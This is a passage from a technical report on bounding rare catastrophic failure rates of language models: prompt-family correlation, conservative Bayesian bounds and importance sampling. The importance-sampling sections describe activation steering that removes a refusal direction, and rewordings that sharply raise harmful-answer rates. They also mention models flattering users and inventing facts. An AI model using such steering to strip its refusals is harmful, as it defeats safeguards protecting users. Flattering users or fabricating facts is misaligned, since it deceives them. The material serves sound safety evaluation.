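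Kaur prefers the beta-binomial to putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials, partly because the exact Clopper–Pearson interval needs a whole number of trials and 10,000/10.9 is about 917.4. The fraction doesn't matter when a test has no failures, because the zero-failure formula works equally well with 917.4. It matters much more that the beta-binomial assumes a particular spread of risk over the families, although many other spreads have the same ρ.

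Suppose that nearly all families are perfectly safe and the few others each fail about 10% of the time. A batch of 100 prompts from a risky family would almost certainly produce a failure, so a test with no failures shows only that the developer drew no risky families. For ρ = 0.1, this is the least favourable distribution of risk across families, and it gives a bound of 0.30%. In the most favourable distribution, a tiny number of families always fail and account for one-tenth of the risk, while the other families share the rest evenly. The bound is then 0.033%, only slightly higher than for independent prompts.

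A correlation of 0.1 is compatible with any bound from 0.033% to 0.30%. The beta-binomial gives 0.13%, within that range, and the design effect gives 0.33%, slightly above it. A developer who trusts the value of ρ but knows nothing about how the risk is spread should therefore report 0.33%, even though the design effect is the cruder calculation. Kaur also suggests generalised estimating equations, a regression method. Its usual error estimates rely on the same differences from the average as clustered standard errors, so it also doesn't work when a test finds no failures.

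### Where ρ could come from

Milder failures are one source of evidence about how strongly dangerous failures cluster. A model that never gives dangerous instructions may still give inappropriate advice fairly often, and the developer can measure how strongly those milder failures cluster in the same 100 families. However, Noonan's work suggests that clustering usually varies with severity, so this measurement may be a poor guide to how dangerous failures cluster.

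Noonan studied the case where each item has a numerical score and the question is whether that score exceeds a cutoff. This case fits severity scores, where a catastrophic failure is an answer that scores above a very high cutoff. Precision depends on whether items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. This correlation can change with the cutoff, and Noonan calls the resulting factor the exceedance design effect.

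In one experiment, Noonan took 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, each sentence with a score used to calibrate a model that recognises names. Noonan repeatedly drew whole documents until they made up about 1,000 sentences. When the cutoff was the median score, the sentences carried as much information as 217 independent ones. When it was the 95th percentile, they carried as much as 621, and the correlation fell from 0.135 to 0.027. The scores and documents were the same in both cases, so a data set's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated.

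In the running example, using the lower of these two correlations instead of the higher would reduce the design-effect bound from 0.43% to 0.11%. If severity behaves like Noonan's scores, mild failures cluster more than serious ones, so a bound that uses the correlation among mild failures is conservative for serious ones.

In other data, whether scores pass a high cutoff can be more correlated than the scores are. Noonan scored a question-answering model on 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. The scores had almost no correlation within paragraphs, but whether they passed the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. This can happen, for example, with pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that are equal half the time and otherwise add up to 1. Their overall correlation is zero, but when one number is in the top tenth, the other is too half the time. Failures at one in a million are also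 much further out than the 95th percentile, and Noonan's theorem doesn't cover cutoffs that move towards the extreme as the sample grows.

An earlier version of the model could also provide an estimate of ρ, if it failed on enough of the same prompts. How well that estimate carries over depends on what the developer changed. When failures are rare, ρ is approximately the average risk in the family of a randomly chosen failure. If retraining fixed nine out of ten risky families and left the tenth unchanged, the failure rate would fall tenfold but ρ would hardly change. Both would fall tenfold if retraining made every risky family ten times safer. Developers often patch particular problems, so it is unwise to assume that ρ falls as the model improves.

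If the developer has no estimate of ρ, they can also assume an upper limit, which Kaur's reporting template accepts. The design-effect bound at that limit also holds for every smaller ρ. A limit of 0.5 would give a bound of 1.5%. The correlation of about 0.9 implied by the industrial-maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ* would give about 2.7%, nearly the same as treating each family as a block. Without any evidence about ρ, the defensible bound is 3%.

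Companies rarely publish the information readers need to make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine documents about frontier models and found only one measurement reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

### More families or more prompts

Suppose the developer can add another 10,000 prompts. Doubling every family to 200 prompts raises the effective sample size from 917 to 957 and lowers the design-effect bound from 0.33% to 0.31%. Adding 100 new families of 100 prompts each instead lowers the bound from 0.33% to 0.16%.

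Adding prompts to the same families can never raise this effective sample size above the number of families divided by ρ, which is 1,000 in the running example. The beta-binomial model has no such ceiling, because it includes families with very small risks that a longer test might still expose. But its gains also become small, since with ten times as many prompts, each family is equivalent to only 43 independent prompts, up from 22.9.

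The developer could also have arranged the original 10,000 prompts differently:

| Arrangement of 10,000 prompts, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size | 95% bound | Failures a day allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 families of 100 | 917 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 1,000 families of 10 | 5,263 | 0.06% | 570 |
| 10,000 unrelated prompts | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Anglin gives a similar comparison for 400 labelled texts, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and ρ = 0.1. The 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate when the texts come in groups of 10, and 9.3 points when they come in groups of 50.

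Starting a new family usually costs more than adding a prompt to an existing one, because someone has to think of a new subject or find a new source, while a program can fill in a template for almost nothing. If it costs C times as much, the family size that gives the most precision for the money is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.1 and C = 100, that is 30 prompts. Families of 100 would be the best choice only if C were about 1,100.

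Adding prompts to a family is worthwhile when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.001, a family of 100 prompts provides as much information as 91 independent prompts. A family provides half the maximum information it can at roughly 1/ρ prompts, which is ten when ρ is 0.1 and a thousand when ρ is 0.001.

### Repeated answers are not new tests

Sampling the same prompt again takes even less work than writing a variant. The developer could draw five answers to each of the 10,000 prompts and report a bound of 3/50,000, or 60 failures a day. That bound would be correct only if answers to the same prompt were no more alike than answers to different prompts.

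Answers to the same prompt also form a family, nested inside the prompt's family. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* divides the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. In the paper's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

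Repeated sampling can still reveal small query risks, as it did in Angell and colleagues' test. But 10,000 failure-free answers to one prompt put an upper bound of 0.03% on its query risk and give almost no information about the rest of the traffic.

The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five answers to each prompt. With prompts as the unit, Kaur's exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. Wrongly dividing the four by all 1,640 answers would give an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, roughly five times lower.

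If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its answers was bad, the four flagged prompts had between 4 and 20 bad answers in total, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. According to the card, about half of the model's answers to one flagged prompt were bad, which Kaur describes as intraclass correlation put into words. If the other three flagged prompts were similar, ρ among answers to the same prompt would be about 0.5. The design effect for five answers per prompt would then be 3, and the 1,640 answers would give about as much information as 550 independent ones.

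### Small changes of wording

Rewording a prompt can change its query risk enormously, so it matters if a test repeats a single wording. Angell and colleagues asked the model Grok-3 to reword harmful requests from their test set as different users might, without trying to trick anyone. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biosecurity, which left 309 requests with 25 rewordings each. The researchers then estimated the query risk of every version by importance sampling, which a later section explains.

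The rewordings often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had a query risk of about 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Phi-4's risk on the same request rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Both examples use the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so they exaggerate the typical change. Ordinary sampling also produced harmful answers sooner for the wordings with the highest estimated risks, so the estimates were not just an artefact of importance sampling.

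A developer who asked Llama the original question 26 times would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of seeing a harmful answer. Asking the original and its 25 rewordings once each would raise that chance to at least 28%. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence that Llama will answer other wordings of the same request safely.

The beta-binomial assumes that prompts in a family fail independently at the family's risk. This is wrong if the family consists of one template with a hundred names filled in and real users phrase the request in many other ways. The assumption becomes reasonable if the developer draws each wording at random from the ways users phrase the request and samples one answer to each. The family's risk is then the average failure rate over real wordings, which is also what matters in deployment. Grok-3's rewordings are only a substitute for users'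 own, and they could easily miss a phrasing that is rare overall but common in one region or profession.

Varied wordings can also lower ρ. If one wording out of 26 has a risk of 28% and the others are safe, the family's average risk is only about 1%. If all risky families were like this, ρ would be about 0.01, and testing extra wordings would be almost as informative as testing new families. Angell and colleagues' published examples give only the worst rewording of each request, so they don't show how common such families are. A developer can measure the query risk of many wordings, as they did, and calculate ρ from the results.

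The families should be drawn at random from the subjects in the deployment traffic, because adding prompts to the tested families can't make up for families missing from the test. The estimate also depends on how the developer weights the families. In another of Noonan's data sets, the share of scores below a fixed cutoff was 89.1% when rows were weighted equally and 84.1% when questions were weighted equally. A failure rate per query requires weighting each family by the amount of traffic it receives, which happens automatically if the developer draws queries at random and then builds a family around each one.

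Families may themselves share a source. The 1,204 paragraphs in Noonan's question-answering data came from only 35 articles, so Noonan warns against treating the paragraphs as independent. If the 100 families in the running example came from ten documents, and prompts from the same document passed or failed together, the test would have ten independent trials and the bound would be 26%.

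## Bayesian bounds for an assessor who doubts independence

Even the highest bound for 100 clean families, 30,000 failures a day, depends on the assumption that the developer drew the families independently. A Bayesian assessor can assign a probability to that assumption being wrong and include it in the calculation.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Few experts have such detailed opinions, so assessors often pick a prior that makes the mathematics easy, such as a Beta distribution. That prior then implies many beliefs that nobody has defended. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then reports the result from the least favourable prior consistent with them.

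Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the method. Their expert states a single belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at certain failure. If y is the stated limit and d is the doubt about it, the chance that the next query fails is

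d + y − dy

The bound here is about 10%, or 100,000 failures a day in the running example. It is very conservative because it includes the expert's full probability of being wrong. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from beliefs alone, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true probability is no more than 1 in 10,000.

Suppose for now that the 10,000 clean prompts are independent. They then lower the worst-case expected number of failures from 100,000 a day to 104. A model that always fails could not have passed them, so the worst prior now puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000. A model with that rate is worse than the stated limit but still passes the test about 13% of the time. Further clean tests bring the expected number of failures closer to 100 a day but never below it, because the expert did not say how the 90% is spread under 1 in 10,000.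 Bishop and colleagues admit that this bound is "too conservative" for most real experts.

A prior that looks pessimistic can still give an optimistic answer. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that if a prior allows only a perfect system or one that always fails, a single success proves the system perfect. The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. The figure of 104 failures a day is a worst case for the expected rate, but the assessor can't use it to calculate the chance of a day without failures, because a different prior gives the worst case for that chance.

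Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for forecasts of future failure-free runs and show how much a convenient prior can affect the result. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests justify a 99% probability that the next 46 runs will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior with the same three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free tests.

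The uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on failure rates above 1%, which a few hundred tests would expose. The worst prior puts nearly all of its probability on a rate of about 2.4 in 10,000, which is much harder to detect. The tenfold difference in the amount of testing needed comes entirely from details of the uniform prior that the assessor may have no reason to believe.

### The Klotz model

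All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace that assumption with a model that Klotz published in 1973. Its parameters are x, the failure rate, and λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous test failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher than x, failures cluster, and if it is lower, they are more spread out than they would be by chance. When x is small and failures cluster strongly, λ is almost equal to the correlation between consecutive tests.

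To keep the overall failure rate at x, the probability that a failure follows a success has to be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A clean test needs one success at the start and then n − 1 further successes, each following a success. Its probability is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

For 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of a clean test |
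|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | Endless | 0.999 |

At λ = 0.9, a new run of failures starts only about once in 10,000 prompts, so the test has a good chance of missing it. At λ = 1, the first result determines all the others, so extra prompts provide no information.

A developer who knew that λ was 0.9 could still calculate a zero-failure bound of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day. At λ = 1 the bound would be 95%, because the whole test would amount to a single trial.

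### How clean tests can lower confidence

In practice, nobody knows λ. Salako and Zhao's assessor supplies a full prior for x, a probability that neighbouring tests are positively correlated, and a probability that they are negatively correlated. Given these beliefs and n tests without a failure, the theorem gives the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the failure rate meets the target.

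The worst prior places all the doubt about positive correlation on failure rates above the target, with λ = 1, so that bad systems pass easily. It places all the doubt about negative correlation on rates below the target, with λ = 0, which makes good systems slightly less likely to pass. In every other case, the tests are independent. The theorem requires the prior for x to have at least as much probability on each side of the target as the doubt placed there.

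Salako and Zhao illustrate the theorem with a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands comes from the hardwired backup system at Sizewell B, a British power station. The station's main, software-based system had a target of 1 in 1,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software originally had the stricter target too, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported it.

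The illustration uses three priors with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000: Beta(2, 20,000), Beta(1, 10,000) and Beta(0.1, 1,000). Before testing, they give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in the target. Each assessor also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. In all three cases, confidence rises as clean tests accumulate, peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that, with a continuous prior like these, any nonzero probability of positive correlation eventually makes confidence fall in this way. The possibility of negative correlation makes almost no difference.

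Comparing three explanations for a clean test helps explain the fall. The system may meet the target, it may miss the target and have passed independent tests by luck, or it may miss the target and have λ = 1. For the Beta(1, 10,000) prior, the table gives each explanation's prior probability multiplied by the probability of a clean test under that explanation. Confidence that the system meets the target is the first product divided by the sum of all three.

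| Clean tests | Meets the target | Misses it, independent tests | Misses it, λ = 1 | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.318 | 0.050 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.432 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 79% |
| 22,000 | 0.300 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 17% |

At first, the clean tests mainly rule out bad systems that had passed by luck, so confidence rises. Few of those systems remain after 22,000 tests. But most systems that meet the target still fail sometimes. A system that fails once in 20,000 demands is twice as good as required, yet it has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 tests. A bad system with λ = 1 and a failure rate just above the target has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. Only systems with extremely low failure rates could pass 100,000 tests nearly as often, and the prior puts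 only 1% probability on rates below one in a million.

The target corresponds to 100 failures a day in the running example. Doubt about independence lowers confidence modestly after 10,000 clean prompts, from 86% to 79%, but the reduction becomes severe in longer tests. After 46,000 clean prompts, an assessor who is certain of independence has more than 99% confidence, while the doubtful assessor has 78%, and that confidence has already peaked and started to fall.

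### Is the worst case believable?

Salako and Zhao argue that ordinary problems can have the same effect as λ = 1, even though hardly anyone believes that a real system fails either on every input or on none. If the test inputs are too easy, or the judge misses the failures, the test will show no failures however long it runs. A 5% chance of such a problem is not an extreme assumption.

Placing all of this doubt on bad systems is harder to defend, because a faulty judge could just as well be checking a good model. If the 5% doubt applies equally at every failure rate, then in the same example confidence peaks at about 92% and falls back towards the original 63%. This seems more reasonable, because an assessor who becomes convinced that the test could never have found a failure should ignore it and return to their earlier opinion. The fall below 63% comes from choosing the worst prior. However,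 the two problems may well occur together, since a careless developer might produce both a weak test and a dangerous model.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a worst prior is only one that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude, not a description of what the assessor believes. An assessor who finds it absurd can add a belief that excludes it, if there is evidence for that belief. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on related methods, concedes that some of its results are excessively conservative but suggests that engineers and regulators can still use them as a warning about claims that rest on looser reasoning.

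The theorem is also less conservative than it looks, because the assessor must supply a complete prior for x, and the examples use convenient Beta distributions. A follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), removes this requirement. In its first example, the assessor states only the doubts about independence and 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Confidence in the 1-in-10,000 target again rises and then falls.

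Very small doubts about independence can matter when the assessor wants high confidence. In another of the follow-up's examples, the system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor has no doubt about independence, the 99% bound is 4.7 in 100,000, or 47 failures a day at a million queries a day. A doubt of 0.35% raises the bound to 10%, or 100,000 failures a day. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing this many independent tests, while the λ = 1 explanation keeps almost its full weight. The doubt therefore grows to more than 1% of the remaining probability, and the assessor can't have 99% confidence in any bound below 10%.

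A few failures can help in the long run. If λ is 1, all the results must be the same, so one failure among many successes rules this out. Further tests without failures can then raise confidence towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number required. But if the assessor's doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as their initial confidence in a very low failure rate, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero, however many successes follow.

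A developer would not want a catastrophic failure just to check that the test works. Checking the judge on answers known to be harmful gives part of the same reassurance, but it can't show whether the prompts are too easy.

### Prompt families have no order

The Klotz model links each test only to the one before it. This may suit an AI agent whose mistake in one step affects the next, but prompts in separate sessions have no such link, so their order is arbitrary. If the developer shuffled the 10,000 prompts, neighbours would come from the same family only about 1% of the time, so the correlation between them would be about 1% even if every family passed or failed as a block. Yet shuffling does not change how much evidence the test provides. The Klotz model also keeps x and λ fixed, so it can't represent an update to the AI model partway through testing.

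The argument about doubt still applies to families of prompts. Suppose the assessor has the Beta(1, 10,000) prior and a 5% doubt that families pass or fail as blocks, with all of that doubt again placed on failure rates above the target. If the developer extends the test to a million prompts without a failure, in the same 100 families, confidence that the model meets the target falls to 17%. Confidence is 37% if the million prompts come from 10,000 families of 100, and 99.9% if ten million prompts without a failure come from 100,000 families. Enough independent families would expose a bad model even if each family gave only one piece of information. But adding families doesn't help if the doubt is about a judge that misses failures in every family.

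Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, group tests by subject instead of order. For example, they put Python and C++ programming in one domain and use the results for each to inform the estimate for the other. They weight each subject by how often users ask about it, and use a set of priors to produce a range of results. However, they assume that each task is an independent draw and runs in a fresh session. They say that agents whose memory links one task to the next need a fundamentally different model.

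### A system that may have no faults

Confidence falls to zero in Salako and Zhao's illustration partly because a Beta prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. A system without faults passes every test, so it explains a long clean run as well as λ = 1 does. The follow-up considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. Clean tests then never undermine confidence in the target. If θ is the prior probability of no faults, φ the doubt about positive correlation and b the target rate, confidence approaches

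θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, the limit is 93%. It stays below 100% because more clean tests can't distinguish a faultless system from one whose test results are perfectly correlated. If θ were also 0.05, the limit would be about 50%.

The probability that a system has no faults is also useful for forecasting. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a system with a 50% chance of having no faults has at least a 50% chance of never failing, however long it runs. If its demands are independent and it completes a year without failure, the chance of another such year under the same use is at least 83%, whatever the prior distribution over nonzero failure rates. This lower bound falls when the forecast period is much longer than the test. In the running example, the first day has 100 times as many queries as the test, so the lower bound on the chance of a day without failures is only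 52%.

A language model is unlikely to be free of faults in this sense. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, applies the idea to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". In a follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao do not expect self-driving software to qualify, because it relies on machine learning. A language model that samples its answers usually gives any text a nonzero probability, unless the sampling rules or a separate filter exclude it.

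The failure rate doesn't have to be exactly zero, though. If the assessor were 70% confident that the rate was at most 1 in a billion, and kept the 5% doubt about independence, confidence in the 1-in-10,000 target would still be about 93% after a million clean tests. It would fall noticeably only as the number of tests approached a billion. Such a belief is hard to support with evidence. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging that a simple system might be perfect than that a complex one has an extremely small failure rate. For a language model, an assessor would usually have to make the harder judgement.

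## Importance sampling: making failures common, then correcting

All the bounds so far start from a test without failures, and they stay high because such a test contains little information. With importance sampling, a developer can instead change the test so that failures appear often, then correct the estimate for the change. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that this method can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

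### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in ordinary use, and let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all cases. The developer draws cases from a different distribution q, the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

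Each case x has a weight of p(x)/q(x). If q makes a failure 1,000 times as common as it is in ordinary use, that failure has a weight of 1/1,000. The developer draws n cases from q, adds up the weights of the ones that fail and divides by n. As long as q gives some probability to every failure that can happen in ordinary use, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate over many repetitions.

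Suppose that 0.01% of the queries in the running example concern one risky subject, on which the model fails 10% of the time, and that it never fails elsewhere. It then has 10 failures a day. An ordinary test of 10,000 prompts would include about one prompt on this subject and would find no failures 90% of the time. The developer decides to draw half the prompts from the risky subject:

| | Share of traffic | Share of test | Weight | Expected failures in 10,000 prompts |
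|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky subject | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 500 |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0 |

The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.44 failures a day. An ordinary test would need about 53 million prompts to be as precise.

### What makes a good proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − μ²]

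Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this into two parts. If r is the chance that a draw from the proposal is a failure, the variance equals

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when failures are still rare under the proposal. The second contains χ², which measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures. χ² is zero if different failures appear in the same proportions under the proposal as in ordinary use. In the example, r is 5%, so the first term is 19, and the second term is zero.

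The ideal proposal is q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ. It produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as under p, so every weight equals μ and a single draw gives μ exactly. Building it requires already knowing μ and where all the failures are, but developers can try to approximate it.

The cross-entropy method looks for the closest available approximation. The developer picks a family of proposals with adjustable settings, draws some cases and keeps the failures. The best settings are the ones that maximise

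Σ w(x) f(x) ln q(x)

where w(x) is the weight of each case under the distribution that produced it. These settings give high probability to the failures found so far, and especially to those that are common in ordinary use. The developer can then draw from the improved proposal and repeat the process.

Maximising this sum approximately minimises D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the chosen one, which is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D draws. In the example, e^D is 20, so an accurate estimate takes on the order of 20 draws. For ordinary sampling, e^D is 1/μ, or 100,000 draws.

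A proposal that is too narrow can make some weights enormous. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) limits the weights by mixing the original distribution into the proposal. If a share α of the draws comes from ordinary use, q(x) is at least α × p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. Even with a useless proposal, the developer then needs at most about 1/α times as many draws as in an ordinary test.

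### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Importance sampling can estimate the query risk of a single prompt, using a less safe version of the same model as the proposal. Angell and colleagues build this version by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it generates text.

One method runs the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averages its internal activity over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along that direction, at every layer and every token, makes the model refuse less often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also moves the steered model further from the original, which makes the importance weights more variable.

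Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the steered and original models' probabilities at every token, and the other switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Mixing at every token keeps the weights finite, but it is a much weaker safeguard than Hesterberg's. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so an equal mixture allows a weight of up to 2 per token, or about a million after 20 tokens. After the switch, further tokens don't change the weight.

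Angell and colleagues choose the settings by applying the cross-entropy method to 10% of the requests. They draw answers from proposals with random settings, then use those answers to score every combination in a grid of settings. They use the best-scoring combination for all 313 requests. On all the models, it gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried.

With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues estimate an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say that 500 draws are enough to estimate a query risk of around 1 in 10,000. At that risk, 500 ordinary draws would contain no failures 95% of the time.

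They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts when asked leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Angell and colleagues sampled the other models repeatedly and found the same pattern as for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

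| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest next word | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request.

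With so many answers, the judge has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. Olmo's low figure is somewhat reassuring, because even if every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the judge's false-alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. But the judge could make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

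### Checking estimates of very rare events

The agreement with brute force covers only fairly common failures. One harmful answer in 10,000 sampled answers gives a 95% interval for the query risk of 2.5 to 560 in a million, so almost any estimate near 1 in 10,000 would agree with it. Angell and colleagues also leave out of the comparison requests for which brute force found no failures. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, they estimate Phi-4's query risk at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by brute force.

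Yang and colleagues test importance sampling on much rarer events, choosing ones whose probability they can calculate another way. In their main experiments, the event is that a particular word fragment appears somewhere in the model's output. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model assigns that fragment a probability. They add up these probabilities until the fragment appears, then average the totals over many answers to get its chance of appearing. Because every answer contributes to the average, even if the fragment never appears, this method gives reliable reference values down to about one in a billion.

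Their proposal is a retrained copy of the model. Training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for departing from the original model's word choices. This training needs no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need some harmful answers to choose their settings. Finding those answers could be as hard as the original problem if nobody has yet observed the catastrophic behaviour.

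Yang and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of events that occur in between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million 50-token answers from the small model GPT-2. They needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even including the 38,400 additional answers needed to train the proposal distribution, total computation fell more than 800-fold.

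The gains shrank when the event could happen in more ways. When the event was three words appearing in any order, estimating the probability of the rarest case tested took 196 times fewer draws and 11 times less computation. For the most common case, training the proposal took far more computation than it saved. Dangerous help can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the results for single fragments probably overstate the gains for catastrophic behaviour.

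Long answers are also difficult because the ratios at each token multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens produces a weight of about 14,000. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to models that reason before answering and to conversations with several turns, but don't test either extension. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building a separate proposal, and keep shifting effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

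All these methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. Applying them to all 10,000 prompts in the running example would replace each zero with a small risk estimate. At 500 draws per prompt, that would take 5 million answers. The developer could then estimate ρ for the tested families, but would still know nothing about other families.

### Learning which prompts fail

Importance sampling can also change the mix of prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this with nine templates for school arithmetic problems. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, and filling them in different ways gives about 100,000 prompts. The model answers each prompt several times, and a prompt counts as a failure if the majority vote is wrong.

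The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, the model has to work out how many of a juggler's balls are blue. When the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly got the multiplication wrong, for instance by calculating 84 × 2/7 as 12. That fraction, one of 31 possible values, accounted for about 82% of the model's failures on the template.

The study uses the cross-entropy method to find such values. The proposal has a separate table of probabilities for each blank, and at first all values are equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the researchers draw prompts, collect the failures and move each table a tenth of the way towards the weighted frequencies of values among the failures. Finally, they mix 10% to 50% of the original distribution into the proposal.

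The savings compared with ordinary sampling ranged from none to 156-fold, and most were below tenfold. The largest came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, where the model had trouble multiplying 35 by 43. With eight answers per vote, 81% of its failures involved a field size of 35, and the saving was about threefold. With 16 answers per vote, the reported concentration implies a share of about 99%, and the saving rose to 156-fold. A larger vote removes occasional slips but leaves the mistakes the model makes nearly every time. The method saved nothing on another template, where the same model's failures were spread more evenly.

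These are best-case figures. The researchers had already run the models on all the prompts, so they knew the true rates and could report the best result among settings whose intervals were accurate. A developer who needs importance sampling would not have run every prompt, and so could not choose settings this way.

The method also needs failures to learn from. For nine combinations of model and template, the study found no failures in 100,000 prompts with eight answers per vote, and it leaves those combinations out of its main comparison. It gives an ordinary zero-failure bound of 5.3 in a million for them, based on a million draws. Those draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 prompts, so they are not a million independent tests. The running example has the same problem, because its 10,000 prompts produced no failures that the cross-entropy method could use to improve its starting proposal.

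### When the proposal misses a family

Importance sampling is efficient when failures are concentrated, but concentration is dangerous if the developer finds only some of the risky families. Suppose the model in the running example has two risky families. Family A makes up 0.01% of the traffic and fails 10% of the time, causing 10 failures a day. Family B makes up 0.02% and fails 20% of the time, causing 40. The developer knows only about A and draws almost every prompt from it. Prompts from B have a one-in-a-million chance of selection, which is enough to keep the estimate unbiased.

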